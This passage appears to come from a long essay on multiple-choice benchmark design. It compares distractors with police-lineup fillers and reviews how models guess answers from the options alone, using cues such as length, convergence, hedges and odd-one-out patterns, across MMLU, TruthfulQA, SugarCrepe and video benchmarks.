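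Two of these benchmarks are corrected versions of earlier ones. TruthfulQA v2 cut each item to a single distractor after critics showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. When the question is hidden, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on the full set, but the fine-tuned classifier still picked the correct answer on 93% of GoldenSwag items.

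In one MMLU-Pro item that the classifier got right, the question asks for a change in entropy. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the correct answer is 0, with no unit. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the missing unit revealed the answer. A person who saw only the options might well choose 0 too.

### What the functional sizes mean

The last column of the table is our addition, which applies the lineup formula to Chandak and colleagues' results. If the classifier's accuracy corresponds to the suspect's share of the choices, functional size is one divided by that accuracy. For this classifier, a four-option MMLU item is equivalent to one with about 2.6 equally plausible options, and a ten-option MMLU-Pro item to one with about 2.4. Going from four options to ten did not make the key any harder to guess for a classifier that had learned what distractors look like,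 much as adding six fillers who look nothing like the description would not make the suspect harder to pick out of a police lineup.

But the two benchmarks contain different items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra distractors. MMLU-Pro's questions might have been easier to guess than MMLU's even with four options. Functional size also doesn't account for how many options each item has. If the classifier were certain of the key on some items and guessed evenly among the options on the rest, it would be certain on about 19% of MMLU items and 34% of MMLU-Pro items. By this measure MMLU-Pro looks considerably worse, whereas functional size makes the two look alike.

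A more serious problem is that these figures are averages across items. Lineup researchers calculate functional size for one lineup from many people's choices, whereas these figures come from one classifier's choices on many items. If the options in a four-option benchmark fully revealed the key for half the items and revealed nothing for the other half, accuracy would be 62.5% and functional size 1.6, but the functional size of each item would be either 1 or 4.

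Real benchmarks can be nearly that uneven. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each Ukrainian item, eight times in shuffled order. The model picked the key 38.3% of the time, which also gives a functional size of 2.6. But it picked the key all eight times on 1,419 items, while guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one item. It never picked the key on another 3,517 items (29%), compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Those items resemble reverse-biased lineups, and as in the police data, the two kinds of bias partly cancel out in the average.

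For a rough comparison, mock witnesses picked the suspect 21% of the time in Steblay and Wells's six-person police lineups, which is a functional size of 4.8 when averaged in the same way. By that measure, the police lineups were fairer than any benchmark in the table. But the mock witnesses had no training, and a classifier trained on thousands of lineups with the suspects marked might have done better.

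### Why training finds more than prompting

Chandak and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning, asking it to choose from the options alone. It scored 23%, a functional size of 4.3. After fine-tuning, it scored 41% on the same kind of input.

A prompted model can use what it knows about exams in general to guess which properties of the options might matter, but it has no information about this particular benchmark. A model trained on thousands of the benchmark's items, with their correct answers, can learn that the correct options tend to be longer, more carefully hedged, or less often followed by a unit.

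*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends k-fold cross-validation for benchmarks that include images or video. Designers usually check such a benchmark by hiding the pictures and prompting a model with the text, but this doesn't show which questions become answerable once a model has learned the patterns in the test set. In cross-validation, they divide the test set into *k* parts, train a classifier on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. Every item then gets a score from a classifier that never trained on it, so the designers can see which items are easiest to guess.

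On some benchmarks, a large model that was not trained on the items can guess better than a small classifier that was. The classifier learns the habits of the question writers, but the large model can also use what it knows about the subject. Guessing by length hardly helps on the Ukrainian exam, where always picking the longest option finds 27.8% of the keys and always picking the one with the most words finds 30.1%. In one item about what children under 14 may legally do on their own, the key is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code uses the word for "minor", so a test-taker who knows the code can pick the key without seeing the question. GPT-5.6, which was prompted but not trained on the exam, found about half of the keys even among items that Ovcharov had selected because Haiku 4.5 could not reliably guess them.

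### Why every score is a lower bound

A high choices-only score proves that the options contain information about the key, but a low score proves only that one guesser failed to find any. Chandak and colleagues also tested DeBERTa, which did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU and TruthfulQA v2. But it could not learn to handle ten options, and on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA it did no better than always giving the same answer. An auditor who used only DeBERTa would have passed both benchmarks, though Qwen3-4B picked the key from the options alone on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions and 34% of SuperGPQA questions.

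These classifiers underestimate the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The simplest case is a benchmark with two options per item, where the key comes first half the time. If *T* is the distance between the distribution of option pairs with the key first and the distribution of pairs with the key second, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + *T*)/2. Suppose the key is the longer option in 70% of items, and the options differ in no other way. The first option is then longer with probability 0.7 when it is the key and 0.3 when it is not, so *T* is 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is 70%. A guesser who looks only at punctuation will miss this leak and score 50%.

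Nobody knows *T* for a real benchmark, because measuring it would require the best possible guesser. But any real guesser's accuracy sets a minimum for it. The 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA v2 means that *T* is at least 0.66, subject to sampling error, and a better classifier could only raise that minimum.

Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as lower bounds on the share of items that can be solved without the question. That is slightly too strong, because the accuracies include lucky guesses. With ten options, a classifier that picks the correct answer for 41% of items may have a real basis for only about a third of its answers. As the researchers point out, the accuracies also don't show that models use these cues when they can see the question.

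### Results from newer models

Newer models can still find many correct answers from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All twelve scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 55.7% of the ARC items. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

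The figures below cover the 8,128 items in Ovcharov's study that Haiku 4.5 could not reliably guess. Only the stronger models could exploit the options of these items. "Habit" is the score a model would get from its preference for certain letters alone.

| Model | Accuracy without the question | Habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 points |
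| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 points |

The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the strongest models might remember them. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one distractor and asking the model to reproduce it word for word. Knowledge of the law would not help, since the examiners made the distractor up. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the exam. But it did not pick the correct answer more often on those items than on the others. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and Ovcharov had no model that was both as strong as Gemini and trained before the exam came out.

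Since different models find different leaks, auditors have begun to combine models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A vote makes the result depend less on the quirks of one model, but it can miss an item that only one of the three can guess. To estimate the most that the options reveal, it makes more sense to take the best score that any guesser achieves.

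*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest audit so far of how often the answer can be guessed without the question. It covers 115 multiple-choice benchmarks about video, with up to 300 items sampled from most of them. One guesser always picks the most common position for the correct answer, and the other, Claude Opus 5, reads only the options. The better of the two beat chance significantly on 78 benchmarks, by as much as 63 percentage points. On ExAct, which asks for expert commentary on physical skills, Opus 5 picked the correct answer on 240 of 300 five-option items, a functional size of 1.25 (300/240).

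On 17 of the benchmarks, the score from the options came within five points of what Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved with the video and the question. Song and colleagues say that such a benchmark "breaks". This is a serious flaw in ExAct, but a benchmark can also break because it is too hard. If Gemini scores within five points of chance, random guessing is enough to break the benchmark. Benchmarks released through 2024 broke at about the same rate (4 of 26) as those released since (13 of 89).

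Video benchmarks also allow a closer copy of the mock-witness test, because researchers can hide the video, which contains the evidence, and still show the question. A model that reads only the question and the options is in the mock witness's position. When Song and colleagues tested Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash this way, the largest margin over chance rose from 63 to 71 points, and another 13 benchmarks broke. On four of these, the better of the two models scored higher without the video than Gemini did with it.

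## The cues that mark out the right answer

A choices-only score can show that the options give away the key, but not how. To repair an item, its writer has to find the cue, meaning the difference between the key and the distractors that lets a guesser pick out the key. A cue may be visible in the options alone, as when the key is longer than the distractors, or only when the options are compared with the stem, as when the key repeats a word from the stem.

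Examiners have listed these cues for decades. *BenchMarker* (Balepur et al.) takes 19 item-writing rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams and uses language models to check 12 benchmarks against them. Fewer than half of the rules concern cues that give away the answer. The rest mostly forbid things that confuse test-takers, such as a vague stem or a second correct answer. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others, so the number of broken rules is a poor measure of how much an item gives away its answer.

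### Options of the wrong kind

One trivia question asks, "Which was the first European country to abolish capital punishment?" The options are Norway, Chicago Bears, ballet and 6. Anyone who can read the question will pick Norway, because it is the only country listed. In a milder case from *BenchMarker*, a question asks for a probability and one of the options is 1.5. A test-taker who knows only that probabilities never exceed 1 can rule it out.

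In its exam guide, the Medical College of Wisconsin tells question writers to put every distractor in the same category as the correct answer, so that the options are all diagnoses, all tests or all treatments, and to rewrite any that don't fit. This is similar to the American rule for police lineups that fillers should fit the witness's description.

The Norway item comes from Hangya, Küch and Gold's *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), the closest thing in AI research to a trial of badly matched fillers. They converted open-ended benchmarks, including TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), into multiple-choice items in two ways. In one version, the distractors were correct answers to other questions, picked at random. In the other, a large Llama 3.1 model wrote three plausible wrong answers, which for the capital punishment question were Germany, Italy and Poland.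 Eight models with one to seven billion parameters answered both versions at several points during their training.

Hangya and colleagues wanted an efficient substitute for open-ended tests, so they measured how closely scores on each version correlated with the models' scores on the original open-ended questions, and reported those correlations instead of accuracies. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.93 with plausible distractors and 0.86 with random ones. On GSM8K it was 0.51 and 0.56. Overall, neither version was clearly better. Random distractors worked somewhat better for the smallest models, and plausible ones worked very slightly better for the larger models. The researchers suggest that weak models often give answers unrelated to the question, so even an absurd distractor can reveal their errors, while stronger models make small mistakes that only a plausible distractor reveals.

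The advantage for plausible distractors was probably smaller than the lineup research alone would lead someone to expect. But a correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, so it would stay the same if random distractors added 20 points to every model's score. The largest models in the study were also far weaker than the ones that benchmarks now have to separate.

*Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (2025) used a language model to rank the wrong answers in *PlausibleQA*, a set of 10,000 trivia questions with ten wrong answers each, by plausibility. Eight models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters then answered 1,000 of the questions with either the three most plausible or the three least plausible distractors. They chose the correct answer less often when the distractors were the most plausible ones. Human judges agreed with the ranking on only 79% of the pairs they compared.

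A choices-only test can't detect random distractors. If every distractor is the correct answer to some other question in the benchmark, nothing distinguishes the key from the distractors once the stem is hidden, and a guesser can beat chance only by remembering the items. The version with Germany, Italy and Poland could do worse on such a test, because a person wrote the key and a model wrote the distractors, and a guesser may be able to tell the two apart. A benchmark could therefore pass a choices-only test even if nobody who read the questions would consider its distractors.

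### The odd one out

One school science question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The correct answer is the car engine, which burns fuel. In a study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the options without the question. Its written reasoning described everything except the engine as belonging in a kitchen, and it picked the engine.

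The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel but belongs in a kitchen. Given only the choices, the model now wrongly picked the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three all had to do with heat or preservation.

This is one item and one model, so it only illustrates the cue. The repair also left an odd one out, because it moved the label from the key to a distractor. That makes the item more like a reverse-biased lineup than a fair one. This does no harm in a single item, but if a benchmark's designers repaired every item this way, a model trained on some of the items could learn to avoid the odd one out and do better than chance on the rest.

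A model can also pick the odd one out for a good reason. In an example from *BenchMarker*, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model shown only these options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it inferred that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur and colleagues count only the first as a shortcut. They also ask the models to guess the missing question, and if the guess matches the real one, they don't treat the item as flawed.

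### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It was mainly meant for models to answer in their own words. To help with grading, each question has several true and false reference answers, many of them paraphrases of each other, to cover different ways of making the same claim. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which uses these reference answers to offer one true option and usually four or five false ones. The paraphrases help test-takers guess, because if only one option is true, any options that make the same claim must be false.

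*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner, 2025) describes two cues that rule out wrong options. The first is an option that implies another. The options for "Can water be turned into wine?" are that it can't, that it can, that miracles allow it, and that Jesus did it. If either of the last two were correct, "it can" would be correct too. Only one option can be correct, so the answer must be the plain "no" or the plain "yes". The second cue is a pair of options that mean the same thing. A question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" offers both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", so neither can be the correct answer.

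The other cue is that the right answer is the odd one out. For example, when test-takers are asked what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake, the right answer is "nothing", and the other options are drowning, dying, falling in love with yourself, and two versions of falling into the lake.

Turner went through 256 of the questions and worked out how well a guesser could do with these cues.

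| Strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 22.4% |
| Rule out options that imply another where possible, then guess | 57.1% |
| Always pick the odd one out | 73% |
| Combine both cues, in theory | 79.6% |
| Combine both cues, as carried out by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |

The combined strategy applies each cue separately, keeps whichever set of remaining options is smaller, and guesses at random from that set. A guesser would score 79.6% by applying the cues exactly as Turner labelled them, though he warns that an error in his labelling may have made this figure slightly too high. When he had Gemini apply the cues without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%, which is still three times the chance score and more than GPT-4 scored at its release *with* the questions. At least one cue helped on all but 37 of the 256 questions.

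Ordinary exam advice would not have prevented this. The NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns in *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020) that when two options are similar, test-takers will suspect that one of them is correct. It adds that a similar pair is acceptable if both options are wrong. That may be true of a single exam question, where such a pair misleads guessers. But TruthfulQA had so many pairs of paraphrased false answers that similarity became a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

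After seeing a draft of Turner's critique, TruthfulQA's creators issued a version with two options per question, one true and one false. They chose false answers that stated the misconception and, where possible, matched the true answer in length and format. With only one distractor, a test-taker can no longer find the key by ruling out distractors that paraphrase each other or by picking the answer that differs from a group of similar ones. Some differences in wording between true and false answers remained, and the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained still found the key 83% of the time.

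It is less clear whether models had been using the old cues. The original method scored each answer's probability separately, without showing the model the options together, though many later users did show them together. The creators found that nearly all models scored higher on the two-option version, and they argued that the extra options can't have been helping much. But two-option items are easier to guess. Suppose a model can answer half the questions without guessing. If it guesses blindly on the rest, it scores 75% on the new version and 61% on the old one. If the cues make 40% of its guesses right on the old version, its score there rises by 9 points to 70%, which is still below 75%. The creators' comparison therefore rules out heavy use of the cues, but not moderate use.

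*BenchMarker* also reports few shortcuts in TruthfulQA. The models found the key from the options alone on 83% of the items, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts once Balepur and colleagues had excluded the items whose question the models could guess. This probably understates the number of items with shortcuts. Several of the options about the lake contain the words "if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake", which reveal the question, so a model's success in guessing the question is little evidence of how it chose the answer.

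### Length and detail

Question writers often lengthen the key with qualifications that make it strictly true, but distractors don't need them. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how a difference in length affects models' answers when the question is visible. They had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options without adding hints, then lengthened either the key or one distractor. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The table shows the effect on MMLU.

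| Model | Original | Longer key | One longer distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The padding affected every model, the smallest one most, and more padding had a larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 65.5% to 70.0% when the key had fewer than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to 84.0% when it had more than 20.

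Some of the gain may have come from the rewriting. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it lengthened the options and might have made that one more convincing, although the researchers found a problem in only one of the 100 rewrites they checked. A single long option also stands out from the others. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened *all* the distractors, models tended to pick the short correct answer, which suggests that they favored the option that differed rather than the longer one.

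Models that read images seem to behave differently. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models to match photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food to written descriptions. For birds described without the species name, GPT-4o scored 62.8% when all four descriptions were short, but 45.2% when the distractors were long and the short key stood out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected, scoring 54.5% in both conditions. Both models scored much higher when only the key was long than when all four descriptions were long. GPT-4o rose from 71.2% to 92.8%, and Claude from 65.3% to 80.0%.

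Length mattered less when the descriptions named the species. Long distractors then lowered GPT-4o's score on short keys by only 6 points, from 86.3% to 80.3%. Length mattered more when Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs, so models apparently rely on it most when they are unsure. The researchers also examined which option a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, favoured at each layer of its processing. The early layers showed no preference for long distractors, but a consistent preference appeared from about the fourteenth layer.

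How answer length relates to correctness varies between benchmarks, so a guesser has to know the pattern in each one. In the HaluEval benchmark, a model judges whether an answer contains made-up information. Mark Kurzeja, who worked with Turner, noticed that the made-up answers tend to be longer. On HaluEval's question-answering part, a rule that rejects every answer of more than 27 characters is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. On the Ukrainian judges' exam, picking the longest option barely beats chance.

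### Hedges, grammar and repeated words

NBME's *item writing guidelines* (2003), from the organization behind the American medical licensing exams, include a true/false item about chronic pain. Three of its four statements use "may", for example that pain may have a symbolic meaning. Such statements are unlikely to be false, so a test-taker can mark all three as true without knowing any medicine. Absolute terms have the opposite effect, because a single exception makes a statement with "never" false.

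The NCCPA advises writers to soften absolute terms in the options, for example by changing "never" to "rarely" and "will cause" to "may cause". It doesn't say how many extra marks test-takers gain from the cue. But softening a distractor can make it true. "Aspirin will cause stomach bleeding" is false as a general claim, but changing "will" to "may" makes it correct.

A test-taker can identify the key by grammar if it is the only option that fits the sentence, as with the "an" that pointed to "Education record" in the WGU Labs item. In another item, from *BenchMarker*, the stem is "The moon orbits an object that orbits the" and one of the options is "mars". "The Mars" is ungrammatical, so a test-taker can reject that option without knowing any astronomy.

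Attempts to remove one cue can make another more common. In GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, 43% of items have options of unequal length, compared with 52% in the original, but 79% have inconsistent grammar, compared with 68%. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the automated filtering used to create GoldenSwag caused the increase. Language models judged the items, and they agree only moderately well with human annotators about writing flaws, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

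A word that appears in both the stem and the key is another giveaway. In one benchmark item, the stem is "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?" and the key is "leave work". A test-taker can find the key by looking for an option that contains "work". Like most grammatical cues, this one disappears when the stem is hidden.

### Distractors that nobody picks

After an exam, examiners can see which distractors worked by counting how many people chose each one. By a common convention, a distractor is functioning if at least 5% of test-takers pick it. The guide *Trusting Your Test Results* advises medical educators to consider replacing distractors that nobody chooses.

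*Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) has a clear example of a distractor that doesn't function. Ten proficient English speakers each answered 50 fill-in-the-blank questions with four options: the correct answer, the distractor from the original dataset, and two distractors written by a model, one meant to be hard and one easy. They chose the correct answer 83.2% of the time, the hard distractor 9.4%, the original distractor 7.0% and the easy distractor 0.4% (two of 500 answers), so the questions effectively had three options for them.

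The 5% convention works badly for strong models. All three distractors in a four-option item can reach 5% only if no more than 85% of test-takers choose the key. If 95% choose it, at most one distractor can pass, however good the other two are. It makes more sense to measure each distractor's share of the wrong answers, or to use test-takers who don't know the subject, as lineup researchers do with mock witnesses. In the fill-in-the-blank study, the easy distractor attracted about 2% of the wrong answers and the hard one 56%, so the easy one fails by this measure too. The number of test-takers also matters, because if ten models answer an item once each, a single pick is already 10%.

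A distractor can also be far more popular than the key without being faulty. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examines a physics test with distractors based on known misconceptions about force and motion. On seven items that no more than about 20% of test-takers got right, nearly 90% of the wrong answers in each of two separate groups were the option that matched the misconception. A filler this popular in a police lineup would be a sign of reverse bias, but the popular distractor serves the physics test's purpose of revealing what people wrongly believe.

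### Two ways to repair an item

Question writers can copy or hide a feature that gives away the right answer, as the police do with a suspect's scar, and the NCCPA recommends both. If the key repeats a word from the stem, the NCCPA advises using that word in other options as well, which is like copying the scar. If the key is longer and more detailed than the other options, it advises moving some of the detail into the stem, which is closer to hiding the scar.

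Copying a feature of the key into the distractors works only if enough of them have it. The NCCPA asks for the repeated word in "more than one option", but if only the key and one of three distractors contain it, a guesser who chooses between those two is right half the time, twice the chance score. A lineup of four in which only the suspect and one filler have scars has the same problem. To make the cue useless across a benchmark, writers have to make the feature as common among distractors as among keys.

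Replacing the car engine with the gas stove removes the tell-tale feature from the correct answer. Question writers can do this by choosing a different correct answer, but the police can't choose a different suspect. The writer could instead copy the feature to the distractors by keeping the car engine and listing it with a tyre, a windscreen and a spanner.

Lineup research offers little help in deciding whether to copy a tell-tale feature onto the other options or remove it. The evidence from Zarkadi and colleagues in favour of copying is weak and concerns memory for faces. A scar also has nothing to do with whether the suspect is guilty, whereas the tell-tale feature in a multiple-choice item may be part of what makes the key correct. If a legal rule has an exception, cutting the exception from the key makes the key false, and moving it into the stem may give away part of the answer, so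 the writer has to give the distractors equally specific but wrong exceptions. If the key contains a hedge such as "may", it is safer to rewrite the key as a definite statement, because copying the hedge onto a distractor can make the distractor true.

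## What a distractor should match: the question or the right answer

Question writers often make a distractor by changing something in the right answer. If the right answer is "increased heart rate", then "decreased heart rate" is an obvious distractor. Such distractors correspond to suspect-matched fillers in a lineup. They share the right answer's length, grammar and category, so they avoid many of the cues that give away the answer in a carelessly written item. But because each distractor keeps parts of the right answer, a test-taker who compares the options may be able to work out which one the writer started from.

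### How the copies give away the original

Suppose every option combines three features, and the right answer is (high, fast, red). The writer makes three distractors by changing one feature at a time.

| Option | Features shared with each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (high, fast, red), the key | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| (low, fast, red) | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| (high, slow, red) | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
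| (high, fast, blue) | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |

A test-taker who knows nothing about the subject can find the key by counting how many options have each feature. "High", "fast" and "red" each appear in three of the four options, and only the key has all three. When the key shares the most features with the other options, this is called the convergence cue.

A test-taker who knows that the writer makes each distractor by changing one feature of the key can identify the key with certainty. If (low, fast, red) were the key, the writer could not have produced (high, slow, red), which differs from it in two features. Only (high, fast, red) is one change away from all the others. Adding distractors of the same kind increases the majority for each of the key's features. With nine features and nine distractors, each of the key's features appears in nine of the ten options.

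Bayes' rule gives the general condition for avoiding such leaks. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a writer chooses *x* as the key, and *q*(*S* | *x*) the probability that a writer who starts from *x* produces the option set *S*. Given the set, the probability that *x* is the key is proportional to *p*(*x*) × *q*(*S* | *x*). If this product is the same for every option within each set, nobody can beat chance without reading the stem. In the example, *q* is zero for every option except the key.

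### Balanced option sets

The vote doesn't help if every value is equally common. Suppose the options are increased heart rate, decreased heart rate, increased blood pressure and decreased blood pressure. Each option shares one value with each of two others and none with the third, so every total is 2, and the writer could have started from any of the four.

NCCPA recommends something similar when two options resemble each other and the rest don't, which is to add a second pair.

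Four options can also balance three features:

- (high, fast, red)
- (high, slow, blue)
- (low, fast, blue)
- (low, slow, red)

Any two of these options share exactly one feature, and every value appears twice. But each distractor now differs from the right answer in two features instead of one. A writer who wants closer distractors can vary a single feature and keep the others fixed, as in (high, fast, red), (high, fast, blue), (high, fast, green) and (high, fast, yellow). Any two options then share two features, but the item tests only whether someone knows the colour.

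NCCPA's remedy for convergence is to rewrite the options so that no terms repeat. It also accepts convergence that points to a wrong answer, but if that happens throughout a benchmark, as it did in TruthfulQA, it becomes a cue too. The right answer is the most typical option when writers make distractors by copying it, and the odd one out when they make them by paraphrasing a misconception. A guesser who has seen enough items can learn which method the writers used.

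Numeric options can contain a similar cue. If a writer adds one value that is too low and another that is too high, the key falls in the middle, and NCCPA warns that this position gives it away. Writers can avoid this by choosing the key's rank at random, so that it is the smallest of four numbers in about a quarter of the items and the largest in another quarter.

### Evidence from exams and picture lineups

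*Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) gives three rules, stated in the language of set theory, for deducing the right answer to an intelligence test question from the options alone. White and Zammarelli applied the rules to two tests and reported an experiment that supported their hypothesis. Deducing an answer this way takes some intelligence, so options that give away the answer may distort an intelligence test less than they distort a test of knowledge.

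Jeffery Smith of Rutgers University, who wrote about convergence in 1982, later suggested that many multiple-choice tests of knowledge are really tests of general intelligence. *Multiple-Choice Answers*, a short note that reports this view, invites readers to find the keys to five questions from Ohio's high school graduation test without their stems. One set of options is 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. Three of the four contain a 7, which makes 2 kg unlikely. Of those three, 7000 and 0.007 are both 7 with the decimal point moved three places, in opposite directions, and 0.0007 is 0.007 with an extra zero. The other two thus resemble 0.007 more than they resemble each other, and 0.007 is the key. (The question asks for 7 grams in kilograms.)

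The cue fails on another Ohio question, which asks what document first outlawed slavery. The options are the Northwest Ordinance, the Declaration of Independence, the U.S. Constitution and the Bill of Rights. The last two overlap, but the correct answer is the Northwest Ordinance, the least famous of the four.

In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985), 39 entering medical students took two 24-item tests of their skill in using cues like these. Four items on each test depended on convergence. The students averaged 64% on one test and 66% on the other, but these averages cover all six kinds of cue, not just convergence.

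Wogalter, Marwitz and Leonard made the same argument about lineups in 1992. If police choose every filler for his likeness to the suspect, the suspect stands out as the one person all the others resemble. Some geometry shows how large the effect could be. Suppose five fillers each differ from the suspect by a distance *d*, in unrelated ways, so that their differences are at right angles. By Pythagoras, any two fillers are then √2 × *d*, or about 1.41*d*, apart. The suspect's average distance from the other five people is *d*, while a filler's is (*d* + 4 × 1.41*d*)/5, or 1.33*d*. If police instead drew the fillers at random from people who fit the description, and the suspect was typical of that group, he would be no closer to the middle of the lineup than anyone else.

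People seem to be drawn to the middle of a set, even when they can rely on memory. In *Effect of Picture Similarity on Recognition Memory*, La Voy cut landscape photographs into six overlapping sections. Fifty students studied one section of each picture and then tried to find it among five options.

| Other four options | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures | 64% |
| Sections on both sides of the studied one | 26% |
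| Sections on one side only | 13% |

Blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the studied section was at one end of the range, students did worse than chance because they preferred the sections in the middle. Another 58 students saw the options one at a time, which should have made the options harder to compare, but the gap between middle and end sections was wider, at 29% against 10%.

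The gap appeared only in the second half of the test, after the students had studied the pictures again. In the first half of the side-by-side experiment, they found 20% of the central sections and 19% of those at the end. La Voy suggests that the bias grew with practice. A witness gets little practice at lineups, so the effect may be weaker there. Landscapes are also a poor substitute for faces. A model that has seen thousands of exam questions is more like the students in the second half.

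### SugarCrepe and the edited caption

With only two options, convergence is impossible because each resembles the other equally, but a guesser can still try to tell which one is the edited copy. This problem affected a group of benchmarks that test whether a model understands how the parts of a scene fit together. The model sees a photograph and chooses between its true caption and an edited version.

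Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, examined several of these benchmarks, whose designers had used fixed rules to replace, swap or shuffle words. The rules had produced distractors such as "The grass is eating the horse". The researchers gave the captions, without the images, to a program that rates plausibility and another that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a program that simply chose the higher-scoring caption beat all 17 of the CLIP models they tested. (CLIP models score how well a text fits an image.)

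Developers had also been training models on edited captions to improve the models' understanding. To see how much of the improvement was real, Hsieh and colleagues recreated the old word-replacement items and compared them with items in their new benchmark, SugarCrepe, for which ChatGPT had written more natural distractors.

| | Old method | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1% | 84.8% |
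| CLIP also trained on word-replacement distractors | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Humans | 95.3% | 98.7% |

Training on edited captions added 17 points on the old items, bringing the model almost level with humans, but added less than 4 points on the new ones. Most of the gain on the old items seems to have come from learning to recognise the edits.

To build SugarCrepe, the researchers told ChatGPT to keep its captions fluent and sensible. They then removed items until distractors outscored keys on plausibility and grammar as often as the reverse, and by about as much. On the 7,512 remaining items, the two programs that scored plausibility and grammar each picked the key about 50% of the time, which is chance.

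Other programs did much better. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and fine-tuned it on the collection that SugarCrepe's photographs and captions come from. They then tested it on SugarCrepe's captions without the images. It averaged 82.4%, while a standard CLIP model that was given the images averaged 72.9%. Without the fine-tuning, the captioning model still scored 79.0%.

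| How ChatGPT edited the caption | Captioning model, no image | CLIP, with image |
|---|---|---|
| Added an object | 97.8% | 77.2% |
| Added an attribute | 99.3% | 68.2% |
| Replaced an object | 71.6% | 90.9% |
| Replaced an attribute | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Replaced a relation | 81.6% | 69.2% |
| Swapped two objects | 74.4% | 61.4% |
| Swapped two attributes | 78.4% | 64.0% |

Length mostly explains the first two rows, because adding something makes a caption longer. The language model LLaMA-2 13B chose the correct caption for 92% of the added-object items by picking the one with the higher total probability, which tends to fall with every extra word. When Udandarao and colleagues divided by the number of words or word pieces, it was right on only 16%. That is also a leak, because always choosing the other caption would give the right answer 84% of the time.

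The last two rows are more worrying. Swapping leaves the caption's words and length almost unchanged, so the distractor matches the key about as closely as it can, yet the captioning model still chose correctly about three times in four. One SugarCrepe distractor has an elephant standing behind a fence and looking at a woman, where the original has the woman behind the fence. Both captions are grammatical, but people photograph and describe some scenes more often than others. The term *p*(*x*) in Bayes' rule therefore differs between the two captions, and careful editing can't make it equal.

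### Using the same options more than once

Writers can avoid this by making each option the right answer to a different question. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Winoground as pairing two images with two captions that differ only in word order. Each caption is the right answer for one image and the distractor for the other. A guesser who ignores the images and always picks the more natural caption gets one of the two right. Udandarao and colleagues recommend giving credit only when a model matches the whole group correctly, which would leave that guesser with no credit.

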